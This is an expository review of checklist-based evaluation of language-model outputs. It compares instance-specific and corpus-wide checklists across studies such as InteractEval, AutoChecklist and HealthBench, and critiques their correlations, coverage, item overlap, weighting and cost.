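Few projects have thousands of users who leave comments. *Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2024) uses only four experts and four language models instead. Its method, InteractEval, adapts the think-aloud technique from psychology and usability research, in which people say what they are thinking while they do a task.

For SummEval, the experts were a journalist, a doctoral student who researched digital journalism, and two lecturers who taught English writing. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. The method builds one checklist per dimension:

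1. Each expert and each model reads the definition of the dimension and four sample summaries with their human scores. The experts say aloud which features of a text matter for the score, and the models write theirs down. The paper calls these features *attributes*.
2. A language model reads all the attributes and extracts up to five main themes, such as structure or logical flow for coherence. It then sorts the attributes by theme.
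3. The model writes a key question for each theme and breaks it down into more specific yes/no items.
4. Finally, the model merges repeated items and removes irrelevant ones.

Unlike CheckEval, Chu and colleagues' InteractEval aims for a checklist that reflects both the definition of the dimension and how good and bad quality appear in real texts. It therefore uses a few human scores, as HypoEval does, but it doesn't check whether the checklist items predict them.

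The finished checklist for consistency has seven items, and those for fluency and relevance have 11 each, compared with 23 to 35 per dimension in CheckEval. Chu and colleagues multiply the pass rate by 5 to compare it with human scores. They describe the result as a scale from 1 to 5, but it starts at 0, so a text that passes half the items gets 2.5 instead of the midpoint of 3. This doesn't change the correlations, but it does affect the average errors they report.

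They tested the method on two samples of SummEval, each a tenth of the dataset, and two samples of ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The ELLIPSE essays have human scores for seven dimensions, such as grammar and vocabulary, and four language experts did the thinking aloud for them. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores, averaged over dimensions and, where there were two runs, over both samples.

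| Dataset | Judge | G-Eval | CheckEval | InteractEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| SummEval | GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| ELLIPSE | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| ELLIPSE | GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

InteractEval had the highest correlation in every row. On SummEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo with InteractEval did as well as GPT-4 with G-Eval, which suggests that a good checklist can make up for a weaker judge. On the essays, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo with InteractEval was far behind GPT-4 with any of the three methods.

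The essay results are also the fairer comparison, because Chu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves on ELLIPSE. For SummEval, they copied most of the G-Eval and CheckEval correlations from the first CheckEval paper, which used a separately drawn tenth of the dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, InteractEval led G-Eval by 0.09 on SummEval but only 0.04 on ELLIPSE.

The researchers also tested three to nine themes on SummEval and found that five worked best. Because they chose the number using SummEval, it may slightly favour the method's results on SummEval.

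### People alone, models alone and both together

Chu and colleagues also built checklists from attributes given by a single person, a single model, all four people, or all four models. GPT-4 judged the summaries in each case. The average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.64 with attributes from GPT-4 alone, and between 0.52 and 0.55 with attributes from Gemini, Claude or Llama alone.

The researchers take the GPT-4 result as evidence that thinking aloud improves checklists, but its 0.64 is barely above G-Eval's 0.63, and the other three models' lists did clearly worse. The researchers also didn't test a version without thinking aloud. A language model "thinks aloud" by answering a prompt that includes sample texts and scores, so the samples alone might account for any benefit.

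The paper shows the correlations for the groups of four only in bar charts, but it prints a test statistic for each comparison. The table uses these statistics to estimate the Spearman correlations, assuming 160 summaries. (For lists from single models, where the paper also prints the correlations, the same calculation is off by up to about 0.04.)

| Dimension | Four people | Four models | All eight |
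|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| **Average** | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that people are better at finding attributes for coherence and fluency, which concern the summary itself, and that models are better at finding them for consistency and relevance, which require comparing the summary with its source. The estimates point in that direction, but none of the differences between people and models is statistically significant, so they don't establish that either group is better on any of the four dimensions.

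The evidence for combining the lists is stronger. Combined lists did significantly better than the models' lists on fluency and consistency, and than the people's lists on consistency. The differences on coherence and relevance weren't significant. By these estimates, lists from people alone or models alone did no better than G-Eval, so InteractEval's lead on SummEval comes entirely from combining them.

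This may not be because people and models complement each other. The combined lists draw on eight participants instead of four, and eight people or eight models might have done just as well. But going from one participant to four did not significantly improve results in either group.

The results may also be due to chance in how GPT-4 wrote the lists. It may write a better or worse list each time it is given the same attributes, and the significance tests account only for the choice of summaries. Generating several lists from each set of attributes would show how much the results vary.

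The researchers attribute this to diversity. The sets of attributes with the least overlap in wording tended to produce the lists with the highest correlations. The researchers also used a statistical method to divide the attributes into five topics. Attributes from a single participant clustered in a few topics, while the combined attributes were spread most evenly. But the researchers had derived the topics from the combined attributes, which makes an even spread more likely for that set.

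The four experts interviewed, three of whom had taken part in the thinking aloud, had mixed views of the attributes. One praised the human attributes for fluency as more detailed and mentioned a requirement to include at least two questions. That requirement is specific, but few news summaries need any questions. For relevance, several experts preferred the models' attributes because some of the human ones seemed to be about coherence.

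The finished lists have the same problem. Two of the 11 relevance items cover logical organization and clear structure, which belong to coherence. Another covers the accurate representation of events, which belongs to consistency. The fluency list includes an item on using both active and passive voice effectively, although a short summary can be fluent without passive sentences.

The consistency list stays on topic, but its items overlap heavily. One is about representing the key facts correctly, and the next is about not misrepresenting the facts. Others cover new facts, facts that can't be traced to the source, and statements that don't follow from it, so a single invented claim could fail most of the list. Even so, consistency had one of the two highest correlations with human scores. Since most of SummEval's consistency scores are near 5, a list that lowers the score sharply for any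 factual error may rank the summaries well.

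## Both kinds of checklist on the same data: AutoChecklist

Most studies test only one kind of checklist and use their own prompts, judge and scoring, so it is hard to tell from their results which kind works better. Zhou and Tan built AutoChecklist, a library that rebuilds published methods from shared parts, to make such comparisons easier. They used it to grade the same 100 texts with both kinds of checklist, and neither kind was clearly better.

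### The parts of the library

A *generator* prompts a language model to write the list. Optional *refiners* then improve it, for example by merging similar items or removing those that a judge can't enforce, as in the study of clinical notes. Finally, a *scorer* has a judge answer the items and calculates a plain pass rate, a weighted pass rate or an average of graded answers like RocketEval's. Users can combine these parts freely, for instance to score an InteractEval list with graded answers.

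Using the same scorer matters because the way a judge applies a list can change the result. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash apply the same human-written lists using three methods' procedures. It chose the better response in 80.6% of pairs with CheckEval's procedure, 83.0% with TICK's and 85.3% with OpenRubrics'. But by default, each preset pipeline in AutoChecklist keeps the original method's scoring, so the TICK and RLCF pipelines differ in both the list and the use of weights.

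Zhou and Tan distinguish five kinds of generator:

| Generator | Kind of list | Source of the items | Methods in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | instance-specific | the instruction, sometimes with a reference answer | TICK, RocketEval, RLCF's direct lists |
| Contrastive | instance-specific | differences between better and worse responses | RLCF's candidate-based lists, OpenRubrics |
| Deductive | corpus-wide | dimensions that experts have defined | CheckEval |
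| Inductive | corpus-wide | feedback or other comments | the clinical-notes checklist |
| Interactive | corpus-wide | people and models thinking aloud | InteractEval |

Most of the other methods fit this scheme. Check-Eval's reference-guided lists are direct, and its criterion-guided lists are deductive, like BinEval's. HypoEval is closest to the inductive type because it generalizes from rated texts, although its items are graded. InFoBench's lists are written by hand, so they need no generator. The scheme groups TICK with RocketEval, although only RocketEval uses a reference answer.

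The library's versions aren't exact copies of the originals. Zhou and Tan changed some of the original prompts to make them work for more tasks, and they require the models to reply in a fixed format.

### Testing each kind on its own data

Zhou and Tan first checked that their versions work. They tested instance-specific lists on 100 preference pairs from RewardBench, using TICK and a version of RLCF's candidate-based method that needs no reference answer. They used GPT-5 as the judge throughout and used each of two models in turn to write the lists.

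| Pipeline | Writer of the lists | Preferred answer scored higher | Scored lower | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | GPT-5 mini | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| TICK | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| RLCF | GPT-5 mini | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| RLCF | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 11 | 35 |

Sonnet's lists led to more ties but not more mistakes. Excluding ties, the preferred answer won 88% of the time with GPT-5 mini's TICK lists and 86% with Sonnet's. For RLCF, the figures were 81% and 83%.

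If a tie counts as half a correct answer, the best of the four results is 82.5%, just below the 83% to 96% that Norman and colleagues' judges reached by comparing answers directly. This comparison is rough because the samples differ. Since Zhou and Tan didn't test GPT-5 without a list, their result shows that the lists contain useful criteria, but not that they make GPT-5 a better judge.

For the corpus-wide methods, GPT-5 graded 100 SummEval summaries. The table gives Spearman correlations with the experts' scores, except in the last row, which gives the average error after converting pass rates to the 1-to-5 scale.

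| Dimension | CheckEval, GPT-5 mini | CheckEval, Sonnet 4.6 | InteractEval, GPT-5 mini | InteractEval, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.775 |
| Consistency | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.808 |
| Fluency | 0.819 | 0.805 | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| Relevance | 0.571 | 0.639 | 0.612 | 0.587 |
| **Average** | 0.717 | 0.745 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| **Average error** | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

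In the first version of the paper, which had only GPT-5 mini's lists, Zhou and Tan noted that InteractEval beat CheckEval on three of the four dimensions. With Sonnet's lists, each method leads on two. The averages are nearly the same, and with 100 summaries the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.61 to 0.80, so the test doesn't show that either method is better.

All four averages are far above the 0.55 that CheckEval reached with its best judge in the original paper. GPT-5 is a stronger judge than Mistral-Large, but the choice of summaries may also have helped. The correlation of 0.82 for fluency is surprising because most human fluency scores are close to 5. Zhou and Tan don't explain how they picked the 100 summaries.

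These two tests can't show which kind of list is better, because the instance-specific methods judged preference pairs and the corpus-wide methods judged rated summaries.

### One hundred rebuttals

Zhou and Tan compared the two kinds of checklist on peer reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference. ICLR reviewers rate each submitted paper and describe its weaknesses. The authors answer in a *rebuttal*, and the reviewers may then change their ratings. Zhou and Tan collected 100 reviews and rebuttals from 2019, the latest year with data on changed ratings. Apparently, GPT-5 mini wrote the checklists and GPT-5 was again the judge.

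They wrote new prompts for four of the five generators and left out the interactive one. The direct and contrastive generators wrote a separate list for each case. The deductive generator started from three dimensions proposed by Ma, Guo and colleagues in *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026): relevance, quality of argument and quality of communication. The inductive generator received 1,000 sentences in which reviewers described weaknesses, and refiners then merged, filtered and selected its items.

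Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper doesn't compare its method with a simpler one. A direct list might include the question "Does the rebuttal provide that comparison?", while a deductive list could only include a general question such as "Does the rebuttal support its claims with evidence?"

Zhou and Tan compared the pass rates with three outcomes:

- **Rating:** the Spearman correlation between the pass rate and the reviewer's rating.
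- **Acceptance:** how well the pass rate separates accepted papers from rejected ones. Ignoring ties, the figure is the share of accepted–rejected pairs in which the accepted paper's rebuttal scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower.
- **Changed rating:** the correlation between the pass rate and whether the reviewer changed the rating, and the AUC. The AUC is the probability that a rebuttal followed by a change has a higher pass rate than one that wasn't, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance.

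| Generator | Rating | Acceptance | Changed rating: correlation | Changed rating: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.253* | 0.296* | 0.143 | 0.587 |
| Contrastive | 0.219* | 0.270* | 0.084 | 0.531 |
| Deductive | 0.267* | 0.282* | 0.242* | 0.668 |
| Inductive | 0.192 | 0.240* | 0.172 | 0.630 |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, p < .05.)

Neither kind of checklist did consistently better on ratings and acceptance. The deductive lists had the highest correlation with ratings and the inductive lists the lowest, with both instance-specific methods in between. Direct lists were best at separating accepted from rejected papers, but only slightly better than deductive lists. Ignoring ties, the accepted paper's rebuttal scored higher in about 65% of pairs with direct lists and 64% with deductive ones.

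The argument for corpus-wide lists depends on the changed ratings. Zhou and Tan write that both corpus-wide methods significantly predicted a change, and they suggest that shared lists may better capture what convinces reviewers. However, in their table they mark only the deductive correlation as significant, and none of the AUC figures. The inductive correlation is 0.172, which gives a p-value of about 0.09 with 100 cases.

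The AUC figures are also imprecise. The paper doesn't report how many ratings changed, but if 25 of the 100 did, the 95% interval around 0.668 would run from about 0.54 to 0.80. That range includes the results for the direct and inductive lists. The gap between the direct and inductive lists (0.043) is smaller than the gap between the two instance-specific methods (0.056).

None of the outcomes measures the quality of a rebuttal directly. A strong paper is easier to defend, and acceptance depends on several reviewers and on the paper itself. A reviewer may change a rating because of another review or a revised manuscript. The test also counts any rating change, up or down.

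Another problem with instance-specific lists is that their items come from the review, so a harsh review can produce items that are hard to satisfy. The pass rate may then be low because the reviewer disliked the paper, even if the rebuttal was good. This would raise the correlation with ratings without making the list a better measure of rebuttals. Expert ratings of the rebuttals themselves would be a fairer standard for both kinds of checklist.

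### Comparisons on more varied tasks

Rebuttals all serve the same purpose, so general items can fit all of them. Instance-specific lists should have a bigger advantage when tasks vary, as several other studies suggest.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on long reports that AI systems had researched and written. At least three experts read each pair of reports and voted for the better one. On about 570 test pairs, scores from a general list written by people matched the experts' preference 48.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when a model scored each report without a list, and when the scores came from lists the model had written for each request. A judge rated each item in these lists from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes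 or no.

| Model | No list | Lists written by the model | Lists written after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 60.8 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5 | 59.2 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.0 | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.8 | 56.1 | 65.2 |

The specific lists clearly beat the general one, but GPT-5's lists beat its own scores without a list by only half a percentage point, or about three pairs. The larger gain came from training the Qwen models to write lists that agree with the experts' choices. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling. However, a majority vote is less noisy than a single expert's opinion and may be easier to predict.

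*WritingBench* (2025) reported similar results from an earlier test, in which five trained annotators compared model responses to 300 writing requests. With ChatGPT-4o as the judge, criteria written for each request matched the annotators 79% of the time, while one set shared by all requests matched them 69% of the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was wider, at 87% to 65%. Expert-designed criteria for each domain did worse than the shared set, matching the annotators only 40% of the time with ChatGPT and 59% with Claude, so making criteria more specific doesn't help if they don't fit the task.

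Neither study shows that every shared list would do worse than instance-specific ones. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of writing criteria for use across many prompts, but did not test instance-specific lists. Each method came first on at least one measure, such as agreement between judges or resistance to manipulation. Selecting criteria that favoured the answers people preferred raised judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Because results depend on how the criteria are written and selected, a single general list is a weak test of the corpus-wide approach.

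Dhole and Agichtein compared general and specific criteria on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Qwen models of various sizes judged answers with no list, with five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 narrower criteria shared by many questions, or with the physicians' criteria for the specific question. The question-specific criteria were consistently best at identifying the better answer. Broader criteria often produced ties because both answers met them.

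But the way the researchers made the worse answers favoured question-specific lists. Physicians wrote the better answers, while a Qwen model wrote the worse ones by following criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. The worse answers can therefore be clear and well organized but address the wrong problem, which a question-specific list detects. The gap might be smaller if both answers addressed the right question.

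With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, Zhang and colleagues report 53.8% accuracy for CheckEval and 50.4% for TICK. Their experiment derives every list from the instruction, so they seem to have run CheckEval as an instance-specific method. The result is therefore probably not a comparison of the two kinds of checklist.

### Shared items, selected for each question

Two studies used both kinds of list to train models. Lv and colleagues trained a research system that had scored 41.8 on a benchmark of research reports. It reached 42.9 when trained on scores from the general list, 43.4 with GPT-5's specific lists, and 49.3 with specific lists from their trained list writer. As in their preference test, how the specific lists were written mattered much more than whether the lists were specific or general.

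Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) got good results from shared criteria in *Health-SCORE*. They grouped physicians' criteria from HealthBench by meaning and, with help from experts, condensed them into 29 general criteria. A language model then picks the relevant ones for each question. Models trained with these criteria did better than models trained with lists that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question, and came close to models trained with the physicians' lists for each question. GPT-4.1 also graded the trained models, using criteria that physicians had written for each test question.

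Health-SCORE falls between the two kinds because it has one set of criteria for the whole dataset but applies only the relevant ones to each question. For instance, a criterion on the structure of a medical note applies only when the user asks for such a note. On questions about health data, this selection raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.051 with all 29 criteria to 0.345 with only the relevant ones. GPT-5, which saw the criteria in its prompt but wasn't trained on them, improved from 0.486 to 0.597.

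## How the two kinds differ in coverage, variety, overlap and cost

The tests so far measured how well each kind of checklist predicts people's judgments. Two checklists can predict those judgments equally well and still catch different faults, and one may be much harder to check for mistakes.

A user wants a summary of a news article for people who live near Mill Bridge. The summary should have at most 50 words and give the date the bridge closes. According to the article, the city council has voted to close the bridge for repairs from 3 March. The work will take eight months and cost $4 million. Buses will take another route, but pedestrians can still cross. A model writes: "The city council has voted to close Mill Bridge for repairs. The work will take eight months and cost $4 million. Buses will take a different route. Buses will be diverted during the closure."

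| List for this request | Answer | Shared list for all summaries | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the summary report the vote to close the bridge? | yes | Does the article support every statement? | yes |
| Does it give 3 March as the closing date? | no | Does the summary include the main points? | yes |
| Does it say that the work will take eight months? | yes | Is it free of repetition? | no |
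| Does it say that pedestrians can still cross? | no | Is the grammar correct? | yes |
| Does it have at most 50 words? | yes | Are the sentences in a logical order? | yes |
| **Pass rate** | 3/5 = 0.60 | **Pass rate** | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Only the instance-specific list catches the two missing facts, because a judge using the shared list can reasonably count the vote and the repairs as the main points. The shared list does catch the repeated sentence about buses, which the instance-specific list misses.

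Neither gap is inevitable. TICK's prompt allows general items, and a shared list can include an item on whether the summary follows all the user's instructions. But for that item the judge has to work out what the instructions require, and a "no" doesn't show which requirement the summary missed.

For a single article, the shared list is more varied. Its items cover accuracy, content, repetition, grammar and order, while four of the five specific items concern facts from the article. Across a dataset of a thousand articles, the specific lists are more varied because they cover thousands of different facts, while the five shared questions stay the same.

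### Coverage depends on the yardstick

Coverage is the share of what matters that a list addresses, so it depends on what is judged to matter. The bridge request has two explicit constraints, the word limit and the closing date, and only the specific list covers them. The result would reverse if coverage were measured against a set of readers' complaints about grammar and repetition, which only the shared list addresses.

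Published coverage figures also depend on what the lists are compared with and how strictly matches are counted. In the clinical-notes study by Zhou and colleagues, ten general items covered 97.8% of users' comments under loose matching. TICK's lists covered 26.3% of the human-written items collected by Zhang and colleagues, but those items were precise and the matching was strict. The two figures therefore don't show that general lists cover almost four times as much.

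The matching rule can have a large effect on the share of criteria counted as missed, even within one study. Dhole and Agichtein counted a human-written criterion as missed if its similarity to every generated item, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below a threshold. When they showed Qwen3-14B the criteria for similar questions, it missed 2.4% of the human-written criteria with a threshold of 0.1 and 41.2% with a threshold of 0.2.

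Some measures even improve when a checklist gets worse. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, deliberately damaged checklists that experts had written for work and programming tasks. Merging separate items into compound ones raised the items' average relevance to the task, since each touched on more of it, but a judge would then have to answer several questions with a single "yes" or "no".

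### Missing, unnecessary and reversed items

Zhang and colleagues measured most directly what model-written lists leave out. They compared lists generated by several methods with human-written lists, most of which had four to six items. Each generated list was for a single instruction, including those made with CheckEval's procedure.

| Method | Items per list | Human items found (%) | Items with no human match (%) |
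|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |

The two methods with long lists covered more of the human items, but at least two thirds of their own items matched no human item. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CheckEval covered the most because it starts from broad criteria chosen by people.

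The figures also suggest that part of a long list's extra length is repetition. About 4.6 of CheckEval's 14.6 items matched a human item. If a human list has five items, CheckEval found about 2.7 of them, so several of its items must often have matched the same human item. For OpenRubrics, about 4.2 items matched 2.4 human ones. TICK's short lists had much less repetition, with 1.6 items matching 1.3. These are rough estimates from averages.

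Dhole and Agichtein found a similar trade-off. With the threshold at 0.2, Qwen3-14B missed 56.4% of the human-written criteria when given only the question, and 55.7% of its own items matched none of them. Giving it criteria for similar questions reduced these figures to 41.2% and 41.6%, but the share of item pairs that were too similar rose from 12.6% to 17.0%.

One of their examples has a more serious fault, which they don't mention. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. In Dhole and Agichtein's format, criteria with positive points reward good behaviour and criteria with negative points penalize bad behaviour. Qwen3-14B wrote ten criteria for this question, five with negative points. All five describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications", so a response loses points for meeting them.

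The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that does everything right scores exactly 0. If this happened often, it would explain why physician-written answers to 300 questions scored −0.035 on average with such lists and 0.366 with the physicians' own lists. Requiring "yes" to mean better quality for every item, as a checklist does, would prevent this mistake.

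A person reading the list would probably notice the reversed criteria within a minute. Correcting a shared list once fixes the problem for the whole dataset, whereas a reviewer has to check every list for it when the lists are separate.

### Repeats act as hidden weights

The bridge summary fails only one item on the shared list, the one on repetition, so it scores 4/5, or 0.80. Suppose the list had two more items, one on whether the summary avoids saying the same thing twice and one on whether it is free of redundant sentences. The summary would then fail three of seven items and score 4/7, or 0.57, although neither the summary nor the standard has changed.

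Adding the two items has the same effect as giving repetition a weight of 3 and every other quality a weight of 1. Repetition now makes up 43% of the score, up from 20%. A summary with a grammar mistake but no repetition also scored 0.80 on the original list. It scores 6/7, or 0.86, on the longer one, so two summaries that used to tie are now far apart.

Yang, Pan and colleagues give an example in which overlapping criteria reverse a ranking. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative answer gets a higher score because it makes a recommendation, which satisfies three overlapping criteria.

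A few repeated items may do little harm in long checklists like CheckEval's, but they have a larger effect in short ones, where each item makes up a larger share of the score.

A corpus-wide checklist needs to have its duplicates removed only once. A list of 25 items has 300 pairs, and a person can read all the suspicious ones. A thousand instance-specific checklists of eight items have 28 pairs each, or 28,000 in total. Software can easily compare the wording of all these pairs, but somebody still has to choose a similarity threshold. This method left clear overlaps in the clinical-notes checklist, and nobody can check thousands of lists for such errors.

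Opinions differ on whether to remove similar items. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a criterion may be important if several roles arrive at it independently. This is plausible for people with different backgrounds, but if one model plays all the roles, their agreement may only reflect that model's tendencies.

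The physicians' list for the woman in labour shows that experts write overlapping criteria too. Four criteria, together worth 37 points, reward advice about transfer or outside help, and another deducts 10 points for failing to advise it. A response that never mentions either would lose 47 of the 75 available points, or 63%. The physicians may have intended this, since the health post can't perform surgery. But a single heavily weighted criterion would make the decision visible, so a reviewer could question it.

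Explicit weights can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written lists gave more weight to the less essential criteria, but the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was five characters simulated by GPT-5.5. The finding shows that the model disagreed with the experts who wrote the lists about priorities, and those experts may have been right.

### Items that pass and fail together

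Two checklist items can get the same answers for most texts even if they check different things. A very short summary of the bridge article will probably omit both the closing date and the pedestrian access. Both items would then fail, but dropping one would be a mistake, because another summary might give the date and still leave pedestrians thinking they can't cross.

Much of this association comes from differences in overall quality, since good responses pass most items and bad ones fail many. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated each response's overall quality and found that it explained 73% to 85% of the association between items, depending on the dataset. Repeated wording may explain some of the rest.

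*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) gives an example with five broad criteria. Across 210 attempts at consulting tasks, the lowest correlation between any two criteria was 0.45, between the accuracy of the data and the usability of the format. If k criteria all correlate at c, their average is only as stable as the average of this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

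For five criteria and a correlation of 0.45, the result is 1.8. Even so, each criterion added something to the decision to accept or reject the work. Three of them did so mainly near the acceptance threshold, where one failure could block approval.

Such correlations are harmless if they arise because both items measure the quality of the text. But if they arise because a confident tone misleads the judge on both items, adding more items of the same kind won't average out the error.

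Shen and colleagues compare correlated checklist items to two blood tests for inflammation. A doctor who sees both values rise shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence. After removing overlapping items, their method gives less weight to remaining items whose answers correlate. With GPT-4o as the judge, this weighting raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a much larger set of about 10,200 human preferences. Correlated items were therefore still causing some errors after the method removed overlapping ones.

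In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues tried the same weighting on fixed lists, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. Averaged over six benchmarks, this weighting was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than equal weights. Their own method, which weights items by importance, gained 2.6 points, but they chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark, which may have helped. Both gains are small compared with the 22 to 28 points that Zhang and colleagues' judges gained from human-written lists, so finding the right items matters more than correcting for overlap.

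Correlations between items are easier to measure for a shared list. If a judge applies the list to 1,000 summaries, any two items can be compared on 1,000 answers each. An item on an instance-specific list may get only one answer per system tested, and with eight or ten responses, two unrelated items can easily agree by chance.

### Items that don't apply

Suppose the shared list for summaries has a sixth item, on whether the summary attributes every quotation to the right person. The bridge summary contains no quotations. If the judge answers "yes" because no quotation is misattributed, the score rises from 0.80 to 0.83. If it answers "no" because there is no attribution, the score falls to 0.67. If it can answer "not applicable" and the software then leaves the item out, the score stays at 0.80.

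Instance-specific lists rarely contain items that don't apply, because their writer knows the request. For a shared list, the two main remedies are to drop such items or to use them only where they fit. Zhou and colleagues dropped them, which gave every note the same number of items but lost checks that matter for some patients. Using the items only where they fit keeps those checks, but two texts may then have different lists, which makes their pass rates harder to compare.

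### Comparing scores and counting failures

The bridge summary scored 0.60 on its own list. A summary of another article that scores 0.90 on a different list isn't necessarily better, because that list may be easier. Scores from instance-specific lists are safest for comparing responses to the same request. They can also rank systems that have all answered the same requests, since an unusually hard list then affects every system.

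With a shared list, a hospital could also, for example, send every note with a pass rate below 0.7 to a person for review, or check whether this month's notes are better than last month's. Such comparisons need some care because the same checklist item can be harder to meet for one text than for another. Including the main points, for instance, is harder for a long report than for a short news story.

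*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases. An answer must meet at least ten to get any credit, a threshold that the researchers calibrated with physicians. Having the same number of criteria for every case keeps some cases from counting more than others when the criteria are pooled, but ten criteria may still be much easier to meet in one case than in another.

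Scores also stop being comparable when each judge writes its own list. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), agreement between judges averaged about 0.24 with independent lists and 0.62 with shared ones. The largest increase came from making all the lists use the same five dimensions. The paper treats this as a warning that judges may agree mainly because they were given the same structure. A list shared between judges isn't necessarily corpus-wide, since several judges can use the same instance-specific list, and should if the aim is to compare them.

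A shared list also produces useful failure counts. If 300 of 1,000 summaries fail the item on repetition, a developer knows to work on repetition and can count again after a change. The item on 3 March applies to one article, so its failure rate is weak evidence about a system in general. To get similar statistics from specific lists, somebody has to assign their items to categories, such as "missing date" or "exceeds the word limit", and each category will contain items of varying difficulty.

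### Writing the same list again

A model that writes a checklist twice will usually produce two different ones. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measured how much this affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three separate checklists for each of a set of programming tasks, and a judge scored the same solutions five times with each checklist. On average, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020 when the judge reused the same checklist and 0.081 between checklists, so the choice of checklist affected a score about four times as much as the judge's own inconsistency.

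The lists' average length and the weight they gave to each broad category hardly changed, so the problem would not have shown up in these figures. Overall, the three sets of lists still told good solutions from bad ones about equally well, with an AUC of 0.842 for two sets and 0.818 for the third.

Errors like these partly cancel out when every request has its own list. If the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.081 for a single solution shrinks to about 0.008 for an average over 100 tasks. Errors in a corpus-wide list don't cancel out this way, because the same list is applied to every task. If it omits an important quality, no score will reflect it. A careful user would therefore generate several shared lists and compare them before choosing one.

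Averages over instance-specific checklists are only reliable if there are enough checklists. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six checklists for each of 45 difficult test environments, and the verdict varied between checklists in 27 of those environments. For the three Claude models tested this way, the benchmark's main figures were 8 to 16 percentage points lower with several checklists per environment than with one.

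Changing the model that writes the checklists may matter even more. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study, GER-Eval, in which each model's lists were consistent with one another but diverged from those of other models. Saving and reusing the lists removes this variation from later comparisons on a fixed benchmark, but a service that writes a new list for each request can't do this.

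### What each kind costs

The cost of a checklist comes from writing, checking and applying it. Suppose ten systems each respond to 1,000 requests. Instance-specific evaluation needs 1,000 lists, while corpus-wide evaluation needs one. But a specific list can be shorter because it leaves out irrelevant questions. With eight items per specific list, the judge answers 80,000 questions, compared with 250,000 for a shared list of 25 items. The shared list is cheaper to write but could cost about three times as much to apply if the judge answers each item in a separate call. The difference is smaller if the judge answers all the items on a list in one call.

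The cost of writing a checklist varies widely. RocketEval's checklists for WildBench cost less than a third of a cent each. In the study of programming tasks, the model explored the code before writing each checklist, and the researchers let it spend up to $15 per task.

Human review is usually the larger expense. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per item, the 8,000 items in the specific lists take 67 hours, while the 25 shared items take less than 13 minutes. Evaluators could use the time saved to review the shared list much more carefully, for instance by having several experts check it. The extra care would be worthwhile because a bad shared item affects all 10,000 responses, compared with ten for a bad specific item.

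Models can't yet take over this review. Aich and colleagues gave 480 damaged lists and 60 intact ones to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the intact lists as sound, so following its answers would have meant unnecessary repairs to most good lists. A simple classifier based on 17 measurements, such as how similar the items were, named the fault correctly for 75.0% of the damaged lists. But it compared each damaged list with the original, which someone checking a new list wouldn't have.

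### HealthBench: separate lists with some shared criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, combines the two kinds. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, most of them written by language models. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in total. According to *ClinConsensus*, the median is 11 criteria per conversation.

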